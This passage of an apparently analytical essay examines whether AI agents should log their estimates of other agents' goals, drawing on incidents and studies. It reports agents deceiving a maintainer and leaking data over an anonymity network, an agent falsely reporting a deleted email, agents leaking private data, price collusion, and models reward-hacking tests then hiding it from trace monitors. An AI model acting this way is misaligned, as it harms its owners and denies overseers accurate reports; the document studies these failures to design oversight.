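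A log would probably have contained some revealing entries, but mostly about people. To deceive the maintainer, the agent had to consider what the maintainer would believe about the invented supporters, and a rule that covered only AI agents would not have required it to log this. The notes would also have been awkward to log, because the agent that wrote them didn't know who would read them. It would have had to fill in the "About" field with something like "any agent that attempts this exercise".

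AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. An entry recording how likely the agent thought it was that the maintainer was a real person would have been particularly valuable, because investigators would at least have had a statement made at the time. They would still have had to compare it with the agent's actions before believing it.

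Nobody at AISI was watching the runs live. The unauthorised actions began on July 25, and on July 28 general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A log read at the end of the week would have come too late, and the network records were enough to detect the problem without one. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and finer limits on internet access. Both would help whether or not an agent was honest about its plans.

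### Two weeks with six agents

The agents in both incidents were taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied a more ordinary setting in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They set up six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, gave them their own email accounts, memory and chat channels, and let them run programs. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The aim was to find out which failures were possible, so the results don't show how often failures happen.

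In one case, a researcher named Natalie told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After Natalie pressed it and approved a drastic solution, Ash reset its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner, Chris, could no longer use the agent's email.

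If Ash had logged both people's goals, it might have written that Natalie wanted the email gone and Chris wanted a working email account. Doing so might have made Ash hesitate, but it would have been easier to require Chris's approval for any request from someone else that could disable his agent. Only checking the mailbox could have shown that the email was still there. Ash misreported a simple fact that it could have looked up, which is a reason for caution about what agents write on harder matters, such as what other people want.

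Other agents were wrong about people's intentions. A researcher complained to Ash about a lost email, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number when asked directly, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. In both cases, an honest log would probably have recorded that the person wanted help with an email problem or a project. The log would have shown afterwards that the agent had been fooled, but a rule that only the owner may read the mailbox would have prevented the disclosure, however convincing the story was.

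The study also includes a case in which one agent explicitly recorded its view of another and got it wrong. Ash wrote about the secret on a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting Natalie's password without authorisation, which it called credential theft. Natalie had given Ash the password and asked Ash to delete it, but Ash had failed to do so. Shapira and colleagues report that the entry later disappeared. If a company let its agents read each other's logs, it would need a way to correct such an entry before other agents acted on it.

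## What existing rules ask for, and how a requirement could be written

An EU law will require some AI systems to keep logs, the Australian government has published advice on groups of agents, and American and British bodies are working on standards. None of these requires or recommends that an agent record its estimate of another agent's goals.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits, but the list doesn't include ordinary commercial purchasing. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, but that doesn't apply to agents that buy steel brackets. The company that runs A, B and C would therefore have none of these duties for its purchasing.

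Suppose the three agents shortlisted job applicants instead. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* would require their system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The article specifies the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must show when the system was used, which database it checked, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention other agents or their goals.

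In the Commission's texts, *Article 13* also requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and to explain how to collect and read the logs where relevant. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to monitor, override and stop it. *Article 26* requires companies that use such a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A developer could decide that explicit models of other agents would help meet these duties, but the articles don't require anyone to build them.

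None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission explains that these are about telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content.

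The July regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises directly, to explain them and to retain data about them. If an agent had recorded other agents' goals, an inspector could probably use this power to obtain the record, but the power doesn't require companies to create one.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss failures of delegation and oversight, and proposes a minimum record of interactions. It is about people working with AI, not agents modelling one another.

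### Guidance and standards elsewhere

The closest match to the proposal is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding report written for the Australian government. Among other measures, it recommends "interpretation logging", which means recording both each message and what each agent inferred from it.

In one example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. An interpretation log would have recorded that assumption and helped anyone investigating the mistake. But Reid and colleagues prevent the mistake more simply, using a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin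 class. If those fields are empty, the booking agent asks for the missing details.

They also suggest that messages between agents state the objective and the task in a form overseers can read, and that agents from different companies both confirm the terms before closing a deal. These proposals cover what agents tell each other, much like Singh's public commitments, and don't require C to record a private suspicion about B.

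What anyone can require also depends on who runs the agents. A company can require any record it likes from its own agents. When agents from several companies meet in a marketplace, the marketplace has to require the records in its terms, and nobody can require them on the open internet. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole population of agents for joint patterns, such as synchronised price changes. They don't think companies should demand full access to the agents they deal with.

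In the United States, the standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, focused on security, identity and getting agents to work together. A private American standard called AIUC-1 requires logging the chain of actions that agents take, according to Reid and colleagues. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a research programme on environments in which agents compete and collaborate, to test the infrastructure that connects them. FIPA's old message standard went further into agents' beliefs than any of this work, but nobody found a way to check compliance with it.

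### Why tacit collusion is hard to fit into competition law

Competition law mostly deals with agreements between independent businesses. A and B work for the same company, so their favouritism towards X isn't a cartel, however they arranged it. The company would have to rely on its contracts, or fraud law if somebody at X was behind it. Competition law becomes relevant if the suppliers' own pricing agents keep the bids high.

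American law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must prove an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Parallel prices aren't enough, even if each firm sets its price knowing that its rivals will probably follow. The plaintiff also needs evidence such as secret communication, or conduct that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone.

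EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation but stop short of a full agreement. A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* case, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

These rules can cover software that carries out an arrangement between people. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking platform had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts, and the platform then applied the cap. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the arrangement unless they distanced themselves from it.

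The GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues studied exchanged no such message. Each agent watched the other's prices and decided that cutting its own wasn't worthwhile, which the law allows human managers to do. Companies can't escape liability by blaming the software, since the Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control. But neither the companies nor their agents seem to have agreed to anything.

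A mandatory record wouldn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a seller's agent writes "the rival will match any price cut", and the entry is accurate and sincere. It proves that the agent was aware of its rival, which is lawful. An entry that also gave the source of this expectation would be more useful. "It has matched our last six cuts" suggests independent observation, while "its agent told us it would" is evidence of communication. For competition law, the evidence field in a log may matter more than the attributed goal.

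### Conduct or intent

Keppo and colleagues argue that enforcement against tacit collusion targets "conduct, not cognition", and should do the same for AI. An authority can't verify whether two executives kept prices high through game theory or through rules of thumb, and a company that uses an LLM knows no more about the model's inner workings than researchers do. This is a good argument about how to measure harm, but they overstate what enforcers can do with the measurement, because an authority that finds high prices and no agreement can often do little about them.

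Some remedies don't depend on what any agent is thinking. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting the data that competitors share, and checking whether a merger would make firms' pricing objectives more alike. Garra tried three others in a simulated market. A warning in the agents' instructions reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an active competitor pushed them below the relevant benchmark. He tested only one model, but it makes sense that the warning was the least effective, because the other two measures changed what the sellers could earn.

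Garra based the damages on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine has no effect on a cartel's long-run price, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price. The damages must also be larger when detection is less likely. If a seller overcharges by 7,000 and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the damages must be at least 28,000 to cancel the expected gain.

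The main reply is that intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. A criminal antitrust conviction in the United States requires proof of intent. The same high price could come from a manager's instruction to avoid price wars, data that a vendor shares with both sellers, or the way a developer trained the model. Those causes need different fixes, and different people are responsible for them.

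Keppo and colleagues' comparison with executives also fails in one respect. An investigator can reset an agent, but not an executive, to an earlier state, remove one expectation and see whether the price changes. Fish and colleagues did something close to this when they inserted worries about price wars into agents' notes. Garra points out that such experiments are impossible with people, and infers that regulators may need to look at agents' instructions and reasoning as well as their prices.

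### What each form of requirement would cost and reveal

Requiring developers to build agents around an explicit model of other agents would reveal the most about how an agent's view of another leads to an action. If C's program can't vote until its planning step has read its entry on B, an inspector can confirm this from the code, then change the entry and see whether the vote changes. The requirement would need little extra computing, but it would limit developers far more than the alternatives and rule out agents that respond well to others without modelling them explicitly. A developer could also appear to comply by letting the LLM choose the vote first and having the program fill in a matching belief about B afterwards. The code would still contain all the required parts, so the inspector would have to check the order in which they run.

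Writing a log at each consequential decision would cost little, but reading the logs would take a lot of time. With three agents, each order produces six entries, because each agent writes about the other two. At 300 tokens an entry, 10,000 orders a year would produce 18 million tokens, which would cost $180 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A person who spent one minute on each of the 60,000 entries would need 1,000 hours. If an order takes 50,000 tokens, testing one entry by running the order 200 times with the original and 200 times with an altered version would cost $200, more than writing the entire year's log, so auditors could test only a sample.

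The easiest way to comply with a logging rule on paper is to write the same bland entry every time, such as "B wants the lowest total cost". Testing with pairs of orders on which B votes the same way after seeing different evidence would expose this. Reid and colleagues also describe "honeypot" tests, in which an agent is told in some runs that someone is monitoring it and in others that nobody is. If A's view of B changes depending on whether A expects the log to be read, the log is unreliable.

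Logs also create privacy problems. When an agent acts for a person, a log entry about the agent's goals partly describes that person, and it may be wrong, as Ash's public "arrest" was. When agents act for companies, an entry may include a guess at the lowest price a supplier would accept. Competitors who shared such entries could coordinate more easily, so a marketplace that collects logs would have to keep them from the sellers.

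Answers on request are the least burdensome form, because the agent writes nothing until someone asks. But the company would have to save each agent's full context at the time of the vote, so that the auditor questions an agent with the same information. An auditor could test the answers by asking separate copies of the agent the same question in several ways and comparing their answers with the agent's vote. This form is especially easy to comply with only on paper, since a developer can add a line to the agent's instructions about how to describe its colleagues. Even without such a line, some of Zeng and Rudzicz's agents denied accepting secret tools when they thought nobody could check.

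An auditor with access to activations might find information that an agent hasn't reported. To conform, a developer would have to give the auditor the same model that makes the decisions, along with enough staged orders to train and test a probe. Sharing the model would expose the developer's most valuable trade secrets, and the auditor would have to repeat the training and testing whenever the model changed. A developer could appear to comply by providing a slightly different version, so the auditor would need a way to confirm that the versions match. At realistic rates of collusion, most of a probe's alarms would be false.

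### What happens if auditors score the record

Companies like to improve whatever an auditor measures. If a company trained A to write entries auditors approve, A might learn to keep its goals honest or only to write approved entries.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reasoning traces. Their models sometimes cheated on coding tasks, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and often wrote about the plan in their traces. A monitor, which was a second model that read the traces, caught far more of the cheating than one given only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor found such a plan. A little of this training helped, but after too much of it the model still cheated at a significant rate and stopped writing about it in the trace.

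Reid and colleagues cite this work when they advise companies to keep both the monitors' scores and the content of agents' messages out of training. Their advice applies even more strongly to a log of other agents' goals, because auditors can't check an attributed goal against any outcome. Even an imagined score can have an effect similar to that of training on a real one, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

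Keeping the scores out of training doesn't completely remove the pressure to produce clean logs. If a company tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the fewest alarms, it has selected for clean logs without training anything. It may have chosen the most honest agents or the most discreet ones, and it can't tell which from the logs alone.

Predictions are safer to score than goals because they can be compared with what happens. One standard method penalizes an agent by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if B votes for X and 0 if it doesn't. If A believes the chance is 70% and reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 5%, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.63. A does best by reporting what it believes, provided that it gains nothing else from a false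 entry and can't influence B's vote, but neither condition holds if A is colluding with B.

On difficult problems, reasoning traces may withstand this pressure better than a separate log. Reid and colleagues note that models can solve some tasks only by writing certain steps down, whereas an agent rarely needs to write a log entry to complete a task. But readable traces may not last, since training for performance could push models towards reasoning that people can't follow. If a developer resists this, everyone who relies on readable traces benefits, but the developer bears the burden alone.

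### The case for a requirement and the case against

Supporters can point to how often agents misjudge each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. Cemri and colleagues attributed this to agents failing to model what the others know, need or are about to do. Bids and votes can show that something went wrong, but often not whether one agent misjudged another, ignored a correct judgement or hid it.

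A record made before the vote also fixes an agent's account while it can still turn out to be wrong. A can't claim afterwards that it expected B to vote for Y if it wrote the opposite. An honest agent's entry can alert the auditor to a colleague that nobody had suspected. Capable agents often model each other anyway, so a rule would mainly preserve evidence that already exists for a moment and then disappears. (The rule might also make weaker agents better at deception, but keeping entries private limits that risk.)

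Opponents can reply that in most known cases the evidence was outside the agents' representations of each other's goals. Private messages exposed the agents that promised not to challenge each other in a card game, and delivery records would expose A's lie about Y. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board before the attack and let the tests continue, so more records might only have made the important ones harder to find.

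A guilty agent's false entries could also do damage, because reviewers tend to trust neat automated output, a bias that Article 14 requires overseers to guard against. If the company would otherwise have spent the money on checking suppliers' records or restricting private channels, the log could leave it worse protected. A general legal duty would also commit developers to one design while they are still finding out how agents should work together.

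Supporters and critics of a required record could both be right, but about different agents. The case for a record is strongest when the agent writing it is honest and somebody reads it in time, and weakest when that agent is the one under suspicion. A sensible rule would therefore treat entries mainly as leads to investigate and require proof that they add to the other evidence.

### A narrow rule for the purchasing agents

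Here is one possible version, which the company could adopt as a policy or put in its contract with whoever supplies the agents.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The order is worth at least 50,000, and the two lowest acceptable bids differ by more than 3%. Orders for the same goods within 30 days count as one. |
| Contents | Before voting, and without seeing the others' entries, each agent records its estimate of each supplier's failure and late-delivery rates. For each other agent, it records the probability of a vote for each supplier, the goal it attributes to that agent, the main alternative, and the files or messages it relied on. |
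| Storage | The company keeps the entries, the inputs and the exact model version for 12 months, where no other agent can read the entries and no agent can change them. It doesn't use the entries, or auditors' opinions of them, for training or for choosing instructions. |
| Validation test | Before the first use and after each change of model, an auditor stages 100 rigged and 100 honest orders. Reviewers who don't know which are which judge them first without the entries and then with them. The rule stays in force only if the entries help reviewers to catch clearly more rigged orders without more false alarms. |
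| Consequence | If an entry is missing, a manager decides the order. If an entry contradicts the agent's messages or the company's files, or if its predictions are repeatedly wrong, the company holds the order and inspects the agents' instructions and private messages. Nobody may find an agent guilty of deception or collusion on the basis of an attributed goal alone. |

The trigger depends only on the bids, so the agents can't avoid it by changing their messages or votes. It also selects orders where a biased agent and an honest one would probably vote differently.

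The validation test could well show that the rule should be dropped. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 100 rigged orders without the entries and 60 with them, with five false alarms each time. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the entries raised the number only from 40 to 45, the company couldn't be confident that they helped, and should drop them. For some of the rigged orders, the auditor should train the bias into the model instead of writing it in the instructions, because an agent may behave differently when told to cheat.

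Suppose X bids 104,000 and Y bids 97,000, and A tells C that Y missed three deliveries. The order meets the trigger. A's record will contradict its own message if it gives Y a perfect delivery rate, or the company's files if it lists the three missed deliveries. Either way the company holds the order, which supports the case for a requirement. However, the company caught A through its claim about Y, not its model of B.

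A's entry about B is harder to use. If A gives a 5% chance that B will vote for X on each of five such orders, and B votes for X every time, the probability of that run under A's entries is about one in three million. A would do better to predict B's votes accurately and lie only about the reason, by writing that B cares about quality. An auditor can't use the rule to disprove that. C's entry may be more helpful, because if C records a 69% chance that B wants X to win and cites two earlier votes, the auditor has a reason to read B's instructions.

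The rule does worse if A and B vote for X whenever it bids and never discuss it, because their entries may then add no information beyond their votes. It also misses the honest mistake in which each agent assumed that another would ask Y for the discount, because the entries predict votes and not who will make the request. Assigning that task to one agent would solve the problem with less effort.

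Holding orders saves money overall only if rigging is common enough. Suppose 2,000 orders a year meet the trigger, 20 of them are rigged, and the full check catches 60% of the rigged orders and stops 5% of the honest ones. Catching 12 rigged orders would save 7,000 each, or 84,000 in total, but the check would hold 111 orders at a cost of 1,000 each, for a net loss of 27,000. If 40 orders were rigged, the check would catch 24 of them, for a net gain of 46,000. The break-even point is about 27 rigged orders a year. The entries account for only some of the rigged orders caught, because at the detection rates in the validation example, the reviewers would have caught 16 of the 24 without them.

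The purchasing company loses money when its agents favour X, so it has a reason to adopt such a rule voluntarily. But as Reid and colleagues point out, a seller whose pricing agent colludes usually profits at its customers' expense, so a marketplace or a regulator would have to impose the requirement. Pricing agents' entries would also need different contents. For each price change, the agent would record how it predicts rivals will respond and what that prediction is based on, and the auditor would rerun some decisions with the prediction reversed.
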